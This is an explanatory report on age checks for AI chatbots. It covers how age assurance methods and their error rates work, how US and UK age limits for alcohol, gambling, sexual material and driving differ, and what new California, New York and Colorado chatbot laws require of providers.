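# Age checks for AI chatbots when legal age limits differ by activity

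## Age limits and the ways of checking age online

Age assurance is any method of establishing how old a person is, or whether they are above or below a given age. A bartender can look at a customer and check a driving licence, but websites and apps have to check age remotely. AI chatbots make this harder because one chatbot may offer several activities with different legal age limits. A 19-year-old American, for example, may vote and sign a binding contract but may not buy a beer. Suppose she uses a chatbot that can role-play a romance, suggest cocktails for a party and order the bottles to her door. She is old enough for some of these activities but too young for at least one, ordering the alcohol, and the provider has only her account and messages from which to judge her age.

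### The minimum ages

The ages differ partly because lawmakers set them at different times and for different reasons. In 1971 the American voting age fell from 21 to 18, and most states reduced their drinking ages as well, according to SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health. A 1984 federal law then pushed the drinking age back up to 21 but didn't change the voting age. Every state now bars people under 21 from possessing alcohol, with exceptions that vary by state, according to *Highlight on Underage Drinking*, a page from APIS, a federal database of alcohol laws. The UK government's guidance, *Alcohol and young people*, states that people there can buy alcohol at 18, and at 16 can drink beer, wine or cider with a meal if an adult is present.

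Other age limits vary within the United States. The US Department of Justice's *VAWA 2022 § 1204(c) Report to Congress* (2024) lists the age of sexual consent as 16 in most jurisdictions, 17 or 18 in others and 14 in Iowa. *Graduated licensing laws* (2024), a state-by-state table from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, shows that the minimum age for a learner's permit ranges from 14 to 16. Most states allow unsupervised driving at 16 or a few months later, but South Dakota allows it at 14 and a half and New Jersey at 17.

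| Activity | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 21 | 18 to buy; 16 for some drinks with a meal, with an adult |
| Gambling | 18 or 21, by state and type of game | 18 for most forms |
| Sexual consent | 16 to 18 in nearly all states; 14 in Iowa | 16 |
| Driving a car | 14 to 16 as a learner; mostly from 16 alone | 17 |
| Legal majority | 18 in most states; 19 in Alabama and Nebraska; 21 in Mississippi | 18 |

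The last row also needs qualifying, because some states let people make contracts before they reach the age of majority. Mississippi counts a 19-year-old as a minor, but its law already lets 18-year-olds make contracts, according to a summary of a 2026 bill on BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Alabama does the same for 18-year-olds who are still minors there, under the statute in FindLaw's *Alabama Code Title 26. Infants and Incompetents § 26-1-1*. A provider that wants to know whether a user can agree to its terms may therefore get the wrong answer if it checks only whether the user has reached the age of majority.

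Legal age limits also change. The Oklahoma Senate's *Hamilton’s Bill Raising Age of Consent Receives Final Legislative Approval* reports that the state's legislature voted to raise the age of consent from 16 to 18. The bill became law in May 2025 without the governor's signature, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1003* (2025). Mississippi legislators tried in early 2026 to lower the age of majority to 18. One bill failed in committee in February, and its Senate counterpart won 42 votes on the floor but failed in a House committee in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Age of majority; revise* (2026). Any provider that relies on a list like the one above has to keep it current and know where the user is to apply the right limit.

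### Four ways to check

The cheapest method is self-declaration, which means accepting the age a user states. The user types a birth date or ticks a box to confirm that she is over 18, and nobody checks. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard for age assurance systems, classes a system that relies on self-declaration alone as ineffective for deciding who gets age-restricted goods or content. It still allows a stated age as one step in a longer process, and for lighter purposes such as tailoring health information to the reader.

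Age verification relies on a reliable record. Typically the user photographs her driving licence and then takes a selfie, so software can compare her face with the photo on the licence. The ISO/IEC standard requires the checker to confirm that the document is genuine, belongs to the person presenting it, and has not expired or been revoked. In *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) describe another route, in which the user logs in to her bank, her mobile operator or a government agency, which already has her date of birth on record and confirms her age to the provider. They rate the assurance from both routes as high because both usually rely on official documents.

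Age estimation infers age from a physical trait, usually the face. The user looks into her phone's camera, and software returns either an estimated age or whether she is over or under the age limit. Software can also estimate age from a voice or the back of a hand. The method needs no documents, which especially helps younger users, but Lueks and colleagues rate its assurance as only low to medium.

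Age prediction means estimating someone's age from how they use an account. A chatbot provider might use software to search a user's conversations for signs such as homework questions or a mention of the school year. The user does not have to do anything and may not know the check is happening.

The names of these methods are not settled, which causes trouble when a statute or contract requires one by name. ISO/IEC classes the analysis of behaviour as age estimation, along with face scans, while Lueks and colleagues call it age inference. ISO/IEC instead uses "inference" for a verified fact that implies an age, such as holding a credit card that banks issue only to people above a certain age. Lueks and colleagues count credit card details as verification. A law that required "verification" without defining it would therefore allow a credit card under their definition but not under ISO/IEC's.

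Researchers also use terms inconsistently. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children and found "age verification" used for document checks, algorithmic estimates, self-reported ages and bare access rules. They propose splitting any age check into the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that someone bases on the claim. In the cocktail case, the evidence might be a licence, the evaluator an outside checking firm, the claim "over 21: no", and the decision the shop's refusal to sell.

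A threshold claim states whether a user has reached a given age, without giving the date of birth. Ma and colleagues point out that a government ID and a birth date the user made up can both lead to the same threshold claim. Once stored in a database, these claims look the same whatever produced them, so a provider that receives one from elsewhere needs to know what evidence it was based on.

### Two kinds of error

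An age check makes a false acceptance when it passes someone under the legal limit, and a false rejection when it fails someone who has reached the limit or stops them for further proof. The ISO/IEC standard calls these errors false positives and false negatives. It recommends reporting them separately, with false acceptances as a share of people under the limit and false rejections as a share of people who have reached it. A single accuracy figure can make a useless check look good, because if 95% of a site's visitors have reached the limit, a system that passes everyone is right 95% of the time.

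With estimation, the two errors trade against each other through the cut-off, the estimated age at which the software lets a person pass. NIST's *innovatrics 003*, a page of results from the US standards institute's tests of face-scanning software, gives the definitions that make this exact. For people whose true age is *x* and a cut-off of *y*:

- FPR(*x*, *y*) is the share of *x*-year-olds whom the software judges to be at least *y*. When *x* is below *y*, this is a false positive rate.
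- FNR(*x*, *y*) is the share of *x*-year-olds whom the software judges to be younger than *y*. When *x* is above *y*, this is a false negative rate.

Raising *y* can only reduce the share of underage people who pass or leave it unchanged, because anyone who clears the higher cut-off would also have cleared the lower one. For the same reason, it can only increase the share of entitled people whom the system stops or leave it unchanged. Lowering *y* does the reverse. The choice of cut-off therefore affects who bears the mistakes, and only a better estimate can reduce both kinds at once.

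Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Imagine a scanner whose guesses are spread evenly from four years too low to four years too high, an average miss of two years, and a legal limit of 21. With the cut-off at 21, a person who has just turned 20 passes whenever the guess is at least a year too high, which happens 37.5% of the time. A person who has just turned 23 fails 25% of the time. Move the cut-off to 24 and the 20-year-old practically never passes, but the 23-year-old now fails 62.5% of the time. (How real scanners perform near each limit is a matter of measurement, and they do worse for some groups than for others.)

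A cut-off set above the legal limit in this way is called a challenge age. Providers can ask people who fall below it for a document instead of turning them away; ISO/IEC calls such a sequence of methods successive validation. The 23-year-old can then still make the purchase, but has to spend another minute and give up some privacy. This works less well at lower age limits, because the people who need the second check are the least likely to have a document. Lueks and colleagues note that German law requires an identity document only from the age of 16, so a teenager who has just turned 16 could be wrongly estimated to be under a limit of 16 and have no document to correct the error.

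Document checks can also produce false acceptances and false rejections. A borrowed licence leads to a false acceptance if nobody compares the user's face with the photo. Clerical mistakes can cause either error. The ISO/IEC standard warns that 05/09/2010 can mean 5 September or 9 May, and a system that misreads the date will admit someone almost four months too early or too late.

### What one answer implies about another

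The case for a single process is that a person has only one date of birth. Getting a trustworthy date is the hard part, but a provider has to do it only once. It can then calculate the user's age and compare it with 16, 17, 18 or 21, and repeat the calculation the next year without asking the user for anything.

A provider often does not need a user's date of birth. Under the ISO/IEC standard, a party that relies on an age check can ask for an exact age, or whether someone is over a certain age, under it, or within a range. The standard advises checking firms not to hand over dates of birth, and to give exact ages only where the service specifically needs them. Threshold claims, such as "over 18", fit that advice. Proof of being over 21 is also proof of being over 18, over 16 and over every lower limit, so an adult who shows once that she is over 21 meets every age requirement in the table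 above.

Proof that someone is at least 18 also shows that they are at least 16, but not whether they have reached 21, since they could be 19 or 50. Someone shown to be under 18 must also be under 21, but may or may not have reached 16. A chatbot that checked only whether users were at least 21 would treat a 19-year-old like a 12-year-old, and could wrongly keep her from activities allowed at 18. If it checked only whether they were at least 18, it would treat her like a 30-year-old, and could wrongly allow her activities with a minimum age of 21.

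A failed check gives less information about a user's age than knowing that she is under the limit. She may have failed because she has no passport or her camera is broken, and neither shows that she is under 18. A system that then records her as a minor records something the check did not establish.

A claim that a user is over 18 stays true, and if it is dated, it can later show that the user has passed a higher age limit, because anyone who was over 18 three years ago is over 21 today. A claim that a user is under 18 becomes false when the user turns 18, and the provider cannot tell when that happens without the date of birth.

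Checking several limits therefore takes more than one answer, but not always one for each limit. Limits at 16, 18 and 21 divide people into four bands, and two questions are enough to place anyone. The first is about 18, and the second is about 21 if the answer is yes or 16 if it is no. The ages in the American rules, however, counting both the table and the learner rules behind it, include 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 21. A system that sorted users by all seven would have eight bands, five of them a single year wide. It would reveal the exact age of everyone from 14 to 18, so the youngest users would lose most of the privacy that threshold claims offer.

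All of this reasoning assumes that the claims are true, and when they rest on estimates, that assumption is less safe for some age limits than for others. If the invented scanner above returns a guess of 21, the true age could be anything from 17 to 25. The person is therefore over 16, but there is some doubt about whether they are 18, and the scan gives very little evidence about whether they are 21.

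### Three questions for a single process

A person's age alone does not always determine whether the law allows them to do something. Driving, for example, also requires a licence. The US Department of Justice reports that in several US jurisdictions the age of consent depends on the age difference between the two people, so one person's date of birth, however reliable, is not enough to determine it.

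Age checks may not be accurate enough at every limit. A check that reliably tells a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old may be of little use for telling a 20-year-old from a 21-year-old, and a cut-off that protects one group will block some members of another.

People who photograph an identity document to prove they meet an age limit usually also give the checker everything else printed on it, and people without documents may have no way to prove they meet the limit.

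## What alcohol, gambling, consent and driving laws require to be proved

A legal age limit applies to a particular act. Alcohol law limits who may buy or hold a drink, and gambling law limits who may place a bet, but neither limits who may read about drinking or betting. A 19-year-old American who asks a chatbot for a margarita recipe breaks no law, and neither does the company that supplies it, though selling her the tequila would be illegal. A provider therefore has to establish whether its chatbot is selling alcohol, taking bets or only giving information before deciding what proof of age to ask for.

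### Talking about an activity and carrying it out

A chatbot can give information about an activity, advertise it, role-play it, or complete a transaction such as a sale or a bet. The activity's own age limit usually applies only to the transaction.

Information has the fewest restrictions. Neither the United States nor the UK sets a general age limit for reading about cocktails, betting odds, the age of consent or how to use a clutch, and the First Amendment protects access to information for American minors as well as adults. A provider may still choose to answer a 13-year-old differently. Some requests go beyond information. For example, a user of any age who wants help making a fake ID is asking for help with a crime.

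Role-play is harder to classify because the user takes part in it. The nearest American precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court treated the games as protected speech even though players act out killings. On that reasoning, an imaginary bar or a card game for imaginary chips falls outside alcohol and gambling law. A state could argue that a chatbot that talks to one child for hours differs from a video game, but it would need a new law to act on that argument, since the drinking age does not cover pretending to drink. Sexual role-play is an exception because the Court has let states restrict minors' access to sexual material since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968).

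Advertising rules mostly concern the audience as a whole. The UK's advertising code, for example, bars alcohol advertisements from any medium where more than a quarter of the audience is under 18. A magazine can use a readership survey to show that it complies. The test is poorly suited to chatbots because each advertisement goes to one person, whose age the provider may already have estimated.

With a transaction, the duty to check normally falls on the business that holds the licence to sell alcohol or take bets. A chatbot that compares bottles and then sends the user to a shop's website leaves the duty with the shop. (Some newer statutes also give chatbot providers age-related duties of their own, whatever the user asks about.)

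### Alcohol

No federal law forbids a 20-year-old from drinking. In January 1983, Congress encouraged the states to stop alcohol sales to people under 21, and in July 1984 it tied highway funding to the drinking age. Under *Title 23* of the U.S. Code, the federal government withholds part of a state's highway funding if the state lets people under 21 purchase or publicly possess alcohol. Under the original terms, a state would lose 5% of certain highway funds in the first year and 10% in the second, but would get the withheld money back if it changed its law later. In 1986, Congress made the 10% penalty permanent and ended repayment of money withheld after September 1988. The penalty has been 8% since the 2012 fiscal year.

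The 1986 amendments also made the change easier for states to accept by letting them exempt people who were at least 18 and could already buy alcohol the day before the state's new law took effect. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the funding condition and lost in the Supreme Court in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987).

The law covers only "purchase or public possession," so states can still allow someone under 21 a glass of wine at the family table. Federal regulations under the law narrow "public possession" further by excluding, among other things, possession for religious or medical reasons, possession in the company of a parent, guardian or spouse who is at least 21, and handling alcohol as part of a job.

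According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, every state prohibits providing alcohol to people under 21, but some make exceptions for work, for religious activities, or when a parent, guardian or spouse consents. The family exceptions often apply only in certain places, such as a private home. Delaware's exception, for instance, covers members of one family drinking in their own home. No state lets anyone outside the family provide alcohol to a minor on private property. *Underage Drinking*, a federal table of state laws as of January 2019, lists possession, consumption and "internal possession" (having alcohol in the body) as separate prohibitions, each with its own exceptions.

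These exceptions depend on who else is present and where they are, which a date of birth cannot show. They matter little to an online shop, because its staff cannot tell whether a parent is in the room. A sale requires proof that the buyer is at least 21.

With home delivery, someone has to check the recipient's age again at the door. Brannon (2026), *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, an opinion article by the person who runs operations at an e-commerce agency, sets out several of the rules. Louisiana requires an age check and a signature at delivery, and the records must be kept for two or three years, depending on who delivers the order. Texas requires some shops that sell takeaway alcohol to inspect each customer's ID and scan it electronically, although the state regulator will not start disciplining businesses under the rule until September 2027. California's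 wine-shipping statute requires the box to have a label stating that a person aged 21 or over must sign for it.

The person who signs for an alcohol delivery may not be the person who ordered it. If a 45-year-old orders a case of wine and is out when it arrives, the courier cannot legally hand it to her underage 19-year-old son, even though she proved her own age when ordering. An age check in a chatbot can cover the order but not the delivery, so the seller needs a way to have the courier check the recipient's age.

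Chatbots have mostly provided information about alcohol rather than sold it. Brannon reported in August 2026 that OpenAI prohibited alcohol purchases through ChatGPT and that Google excluded alcohol from direct checkout in its AI Mode.

### Gambling

The legal age for gambling in the United States depends on the state and the product. Foley & Lardner's *Online Sports Betting Tracker* (2026), a law firm's guide to state rules, lists 39 states, plus Washington, D.C., that have legalised sports betting in some form. Most set the age at 21. In April 2026, Dorson's *Kentucky Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Raised Minimum Betting Age* listed six places that allowed it at 18: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Wyoming and Washington, D.C. The Kentucky bill became law despite the veto and raised the state's age to 21 on 15 July, according to the Owensboro Times' *New Kentucky laws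 take effect across commonwealth* (2026). Dorson notes that many betting companies had already been refusing Kentuckians under 21, even though the law allowed them to bet at 18.

One state can also have two gambling ages. SoloAzar's *Kentucky proposal seeks to raise sports betting age to 21* reported that the Kentucky bill, as introduced, left the age for betting on horse races at 18, even on the slot-like machines at racetracks. New Jersey requires online casino and sports betting customers to be 21, but *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:69Q-1.4* sets the age at 18 for accounts used for fixed-odds betting on horse races.

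Sometimes the dispute is about whether a product counts as gambling. Kalshi runs a prediction market, where customers buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a team winning a game. It accepted New Yorkers from the age of 18, although the state's minimum age for mobile sports betting is 21, according to Gaming Intelligence's *New York sues Kalshi for illegal gambling*. The state's attorney general sued in July 2026. On 2 December the governor announced that a state court had temporarily barred Kalshi from offering sports contracts to New Yorkers under 21, according to Marquez (2026) in *Kalshi's access battles continue with New York under-21 ban*. The New York City Council had counted 51,000 registered Kalshi users aged 18 to 21 in the city. Even with an exact birth date for each of them, Kalshi could not know which age limit to apply until the courts decide whether its contracts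 are gambling.

Even where the age is clear, a licensed operator has to establish more than age. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Internet or mobile gaming accounts* sets out what a casino must do before it opens an online account:

- It creates a file with the customer's verified legal name, date of birth and home address (a post office box will not do), and records how and when it verified them.
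- It compares these details with several sources of data, or has staff examine the customer's documents.
- It carries out a further identity check. The customer might answer security questions within three attempts and five minutes, or the casino might confirm that the phone number belongs to a device the customer uses.
- It confirms that the customer is at least 21 and is not on a list of people barred from gambling.

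Each customer may have only one account with each gaming site and may not let anyone else use it, which could also be a problem for users who want an AI agent to bet for them. Once the casino has verified the date of birth, it may not change the record without notifying the regulator. Kentucky's statute is much looser. It requires "commercially and technologically reasonable procedures" to keep out people under 21, and lets operators rely on third-party information to verify that a customer may open an account.

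State of New Jersey rules separately require the gaming system to detect a customer's location when she logs in. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, the customer's contract must forbid betting from outside the state and include her consent to location monitoring. An operator can verify a date of birth once and keep it, but it has to check location at each login because the customer may have moved.

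The third requirement concerns self-exclusion, in which people ask gambling companies to refuse their bets, usually because they have trouble stopping. New Jersey's Division of Gaming Enforcement warns that anyone found gambling while on its list forfeits the winnings. In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote multi-operator SR code* requires most online gambling companies to join a national scheme called GAMSTOP. An operator must refuse a bet from a 40-year-old who has excluded himself even if he proves that he is over 21, so it needs to know who he is to check the list.

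*Reminder of identity verification requirements for remote operators*, by the regulator's staff (Rhodes and Webster, 2026), reports that some gambling companies had registered customers under a middle name instead of a first name, so their records no longer matched GAMSTOP's. Other companies had accepted an initial, a nickname or a business address. Rhodes and Webster say a check must at least show that the customer exists and that the name, address and date of birth all belong to the same person. An "over 18" credential is attractive because it hides all three, but for the same reason it cannot meet that standard.

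The Gambling Commission's *Customer identity verification* condition requires online operators to verify a customer's identity before she gambles. Its *Remote SR code* requires them to verify her age earlier, before she deposits money or plays a free version of a gambling game. A licensed online casino in Britain must therefore check a user's age before she plays blackjack for pretend chips. The rule binds only licence holders, so a chatbot whose provider has no gambling licence can deal the same hand without breaking it. American law usually defines gambling as staking something of value on chance for a prize, which also excludes a game with neither stake nor prize. In both countries, a chatbot that explains how to count cards is providing information rather than gambling.

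### Sexual consent and sexual material

Whether the law allows two people to have sex often depends on both of their ages. In Colorado the general age of consent is 17, but a 15- or 16-year-old may have a partner who is less than ten years older, and for those under 15 the gap must be less than four years. California sets the age at 18 and makes no such exception for unmarried couples, though the offence is less serious if the gap is three years or less.

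These close-in-age rules also explain why the US Department of Justice lists 14 for Iowa. Under Iowa's statute, sex with a 14- or 15-year-old is a crime if the other person is at least four years older, among other circumstances. A 15-year-old may lawfully have a 17-year-old partner but not a 30-year-old one. A system that stored 14 as Iowa's limit would therefore be wrong for almost every adult.

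Whether sex is legal can depend on the relationship between two people as much as on the gap between their ages. In England and Wales the age of consent is 16, but the Sexual Offences Act 2003 raises it to 18 where the older person holds a position of trust, such as a teacher at the younger person's school. Parliament extended the rule to sports coaches and religious leaders in 2022. A 17-year-old may therefore have sex with her 19-year-old boyfriend but not with her 24-year-old coach, and proof of her age would not show which case applied.

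Age-of-consent laws do not require anyone to check ages in advance or keep records. Police and courts look into the people's ages and relationship afterwards. English law excuses an adult who reasonably believed the other person was at least 16, unless that person was under 13, while many American states do not accept an honest mistake about age. These laws therefore give chatbot providers no age-check procedure to copy at sign-up.

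Sexual material comes under different laws, and their usual age limit is 18. Some of these laws concern the age of the person shown. US federal law treats anyone under 18 as a minor in sexual images, so two 17-year-olds who may lawfully have sex in their state can commit a federal crime by filming it. Kentucky extended its own law to computer-generated images of minors in 2026, according to the Owensboro Times. Checking the user's age does not satisfy these laws. If a chatbot makes a sexual image of a child, proof that the user who asked for it is 40 gives the provider no defence.

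Texas requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). An earlier New York law, at issue in *Ginsberg*, protected only people under 17. The Texas law accepts checks based on government ID or transaction records, and it forbids the checker to keep identifying information after the check. New Jersey's gambling rules instead require a lasting file with a verified name and address. A company that did both kinds of check would have to keep the two sets of data apart, even if the user had shown the same driving licence for each.

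The relevant age limit for sexual role-play with a chatbot is 18, the minimum age for viewing sexual material. Age-of-consent laws don't apply because they cover sexual acts between people, and a chatbot is software. A provider would be mistaken to open such role-play to 16-year-olds on the grounds that the age of consent in their state is 16. The age of consent would matter if the product introduced users to each other, as a dating app does.

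The reach of the viewer laws is less certain. A general-purpose chatbot that mostly answers questions about homework and spreadsheets probably falls well below the one-third threshold in Texas, whatever a few users do with it. Legislators have started to fill this gap with rules written for chatbots. These laws and rules do not turn information about sex into adult material. A 15-year-old who asks about the age of consent or how contraception works is asking for information that health services publish for people her age.

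### Driving

Driving law requires a licence, and age is only one of the conditions for getting one. Most American states use graduated licensing, which lifts restrictions on new drivers in stages. New Jersey starts with supervised driving at 16. At 17, a driver who has passed the road test may drive without supervision, but not after 11 at night and usually with no more than one passenger. The restrictions can end at 18.

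An age check does not establish whether someone may legally drive. In New Jersey, a 17-year-old who has passed her driving test may drive home at nine in the evening, but not at midnight without a good reason. A 17-year-old who has not passed may not drive unsupervised at any hour. An age check would give the same result in all three cases, and it would also pass a 50-year-old whose licence a court suspended last month.

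The state licensing agency does the main check once, before it issues a driving licence. Police officers may ask to see the licence on the road, and car-rental companies have to look at it too. Florida law, for example, requires a rental company to verify that the renter has a valid licence and to record its number.

Many Americans also use a driving licence to prove their age, which is easy to confuse with proving that they may drive. A suspended licence still carries the right date of birth, so it can be good evidence that its holder is 21 even though it does not entitle him to drive. If software keeps only the claim "Over 21: yes" from a valid licence, that may be enough for a wine shop, but a rental company cannot tell from it whether the user has a licence at all.

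Rental companies set their own age limits in addition to those in driving law. Many American companies set a minimum of 21 and charge drivers under 25 more because they cost more to insure. State law can restrict these limits. New York forbids rental companies to refuse drivers aged 18 or over because of their age if insurance is available for them, though the companies may pass on the extra insurance cost. A chatbot that books a rental car has to account for the company's minimum age, any state law that overrides it, and the licence requirement. None of these applies to a chatbot that only explains how to parallel park or plays the examiner in a practice theory test.

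### How much easier the UK is

The UK sets 18 as the age of majority and the minimum age for buying alcohol and for most gambling, and its law on sexual images also protects everyone under 18. A British 19-year-old therefore needs to prove only once that she is over 18 to meet all of these limits. In the US, a 19-year-old is old enough for sexual material but too young to buy alcohol in any state or to bet on sports in most states.

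| Purpose | Is proof of being over 18 enough in the United States? | Is it enough in the UK? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying alcohol | No, the age is 21 | Yes |
| Betting on sports online | No; most states set 21, and operators need identity and location | For age, but operators also need identity |
| Seeing sexual material | Usually | Yes |
| Sexual consent | Usually, except in some positions of trust | Usually, with similar exceptions |
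| Driving a car | No, a licence is necessary | No, a licence is necessary |

Not all of these age limits are 18. CMS Law-Now's *Gambling White Paper consultations* (2023) notes that under-18s may not enter casinos or betting shops but may enter bingo halls, as long as staff keep them out of the adult-only areas. The age of consent is 16, and the minimum driving age is 17.

Activities with the same age limit can also require different standards of proof. British shops that sell alcohol rely largely on the cashier's judgement. The gambling law firm Harris Hagan describes a scheme called Challenge 25, in which the trade encourages customers who are over 18 but look under 25 to carry ID. Staff decide whom to check by appearance, so a customer who looks 40 may never have to prove their age.

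For online alcohol sales in England and Wales, the duty to check age comes mainly from licence conditions, which require each seller to have an age verification policy. The Licensing Act 2003 makes it an offence to deliver alcohol to someone under 18, but this does not apply to deliveries at the buyer's home or workplace. Brannon writes that UK retailers must verify the recipient's age at delivery, which is stricter than the Act.

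Online gambling operators, by contrast, must verify every customer's name, address and date of birth, even if the customer is obviously an adult. A British chatbot provider could therefore reuse one "over 18" claim for a wine shop and for sexual role-play, but a betting company would still have to verify the same user's identity.

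## What chatbot laws require providers to know about a user's age

Alcohol, gambling and driving laws mostly don't restrict a chatbot's provider if the chatbot only talks with users, but newer American laws regulate the conversation itself. By July 2026, twelve states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, a report by LaCasse for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Many of these laws protect minors only once the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. California, New York and Colorado have passed laws that also require providers to find out whether a user is under 18, or to design the product so that they don't need to know. All three laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of California's duties start later.

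### California

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to LegiScan's copy of the statute, *CA SB243*, it covers any system with human-like responses that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Coverage depends on what the system can do, whatever its maker intended. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026), two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, conclude that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. It does not cover customer service bots, certain video game characters or stand-alone voice assistants.

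SB 243 requires the operator, as these laws call the provider, to have a protocol for any user who expresses suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and give them some protection from sexually explicit content. The law doesn't require the operator to ask anyone's age. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, pointed out in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that what an operator "knows" may depend on what information it collects, so a company that collects little may know of few minors it has to protect. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, according to the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

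SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, replaces the rules for known minors. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. It can determine age in two ways:

- **In an app**, the operator requests an age signal from the operating system or app store. The signal places the user in one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the operator as actually knowing the user's age range.
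- **Where the signal cannot settle the matter**, as in a web browser, the operator must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law and have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor".

The state's attorney general proposed rules on that second standard in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. Eichen and Leong report that the draft allows facial age estimation, government ID, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. It rejects self-declaration and terms-of-service clauses limiting the product to adults.

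The app route is more lenient because the signal passes on the age somebody entered during device setup. A 15-year-old who typed an adult's birth date into a new phone will look like an adult to a chatbot app. If she opens the same chatbot in a browser, the proposed rules would not let the operator rely on that date.

SB 1119 defines a child as anyone under 18. By default, a child's account has no memory of earlier conversations and no push notifications. Sessions are limited to one hour each and two hours a day in total, and only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to drink alcohol.

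A few rules change at 16. Operators may turn memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add controls that keep memory from weakening the other safeguards. They must let parents block the chatbot entirely for a child under 16, but need not do so for older teenagers. An operator can avoid most of these duties by keeping children out, but it must then check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

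Treating every user as a child avoids age checks, but it subjects adults to the time limits and the block on memory until the operator has actual knowledge that they are not children. A provider whose customers use its chatbot all day at work is unlikely to accept a two-hour limit. This approach better suits a small product with short conversations.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations can sue for damages.

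CalMatters (2026), whose bill tracker reproduces the same text, lists SB 1119 as Chapter 190 of the year's statutes. The duty to determine age has no delayed start, so it begins on 1 January 2027, while the new protections for children begin on 1 July. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors without delaying the deletion. Read literally, the law leaves California with neither the old nor the new special rules for children for six months, even though operators must already determine who is a child.

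### New York

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it is considered a companion. Systems for customer service, research and technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on topics outside their specified purpose. An airline's booking bot could qualify, but a general assistant does not, because it holds open-ended conversations on a broad range of topics. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt.

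The law does not ban minors from chatbots. It restricts twelve kinds of feature, which it calls unsafe:

- Outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions.
- Outputs implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them.
- Personal opinions or emotional appeals.
- Flattery or sycophancy.
- Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions.
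- Use of health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before.
- Deception of minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature.
- Any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general identifies in regulations.
- Promotion or facilitation of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful drug or alcohol use.
- Encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help.
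- Optimisation for engagement that overrides the safety guardrails.
- Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A chatbot that calls a question excellent may be flattering the user, and one that remembers from last week that the user is going through a divorce is using personal information from an earlier session. Most general-purpose chatbots probably have at least one of the twelve features, so their operators will have to redesign them or check ages.

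The text defines a "covered minor" as a user the operator actually knows is under 18. Under that definition alone, operators would have a reason never to ask users their age, but they may provide a restricted feature only if they have also used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a covered minor. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Fox Rothschild concluded that this requirement effectively shifts the burden towards actively checking age. An adult who refuses a check can still use the chatbot, but without the twelve restricted features.

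Regulations under the state's law on addictive social media feeds, or new ones under the chatbot law, are to set the permitted methods. Where no such rules are in effect, the statute sets a fallback standard. A method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep little data. Operators may accept a user's own word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. An outside firm that inspected a licence and told the operator only that the user was over 18 could meet the anonymity option.

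Under the fallback standard, the operator may use the information it collects only to determine whether the user is a minor, and must delete it immediately after trying to do so unless another law requires the operator to keep it. This makes it hard to reuse the check for other age limits. For example, an operator that reads a birth date from a licence to unlock a restricted feature cannot save the date to check later whether the user is old enough to buy wine.

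The operator also needs to know where users are, because the law does not apply to someone physically outside New York. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

### Colorado

Colorado's governor signed HB 26-1263 on 29 May 2026. The law covers AI systems that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Operators must use "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods to estimate the ages of account holders and other users. An age range is enough, according to the fiscal note on the enacted law, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026).

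Once the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must stop offering points or rewards for using the chatbot more. It must also take measures against sexually explicit output and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and give the minor or a parent tools to manage privacy and account settings.

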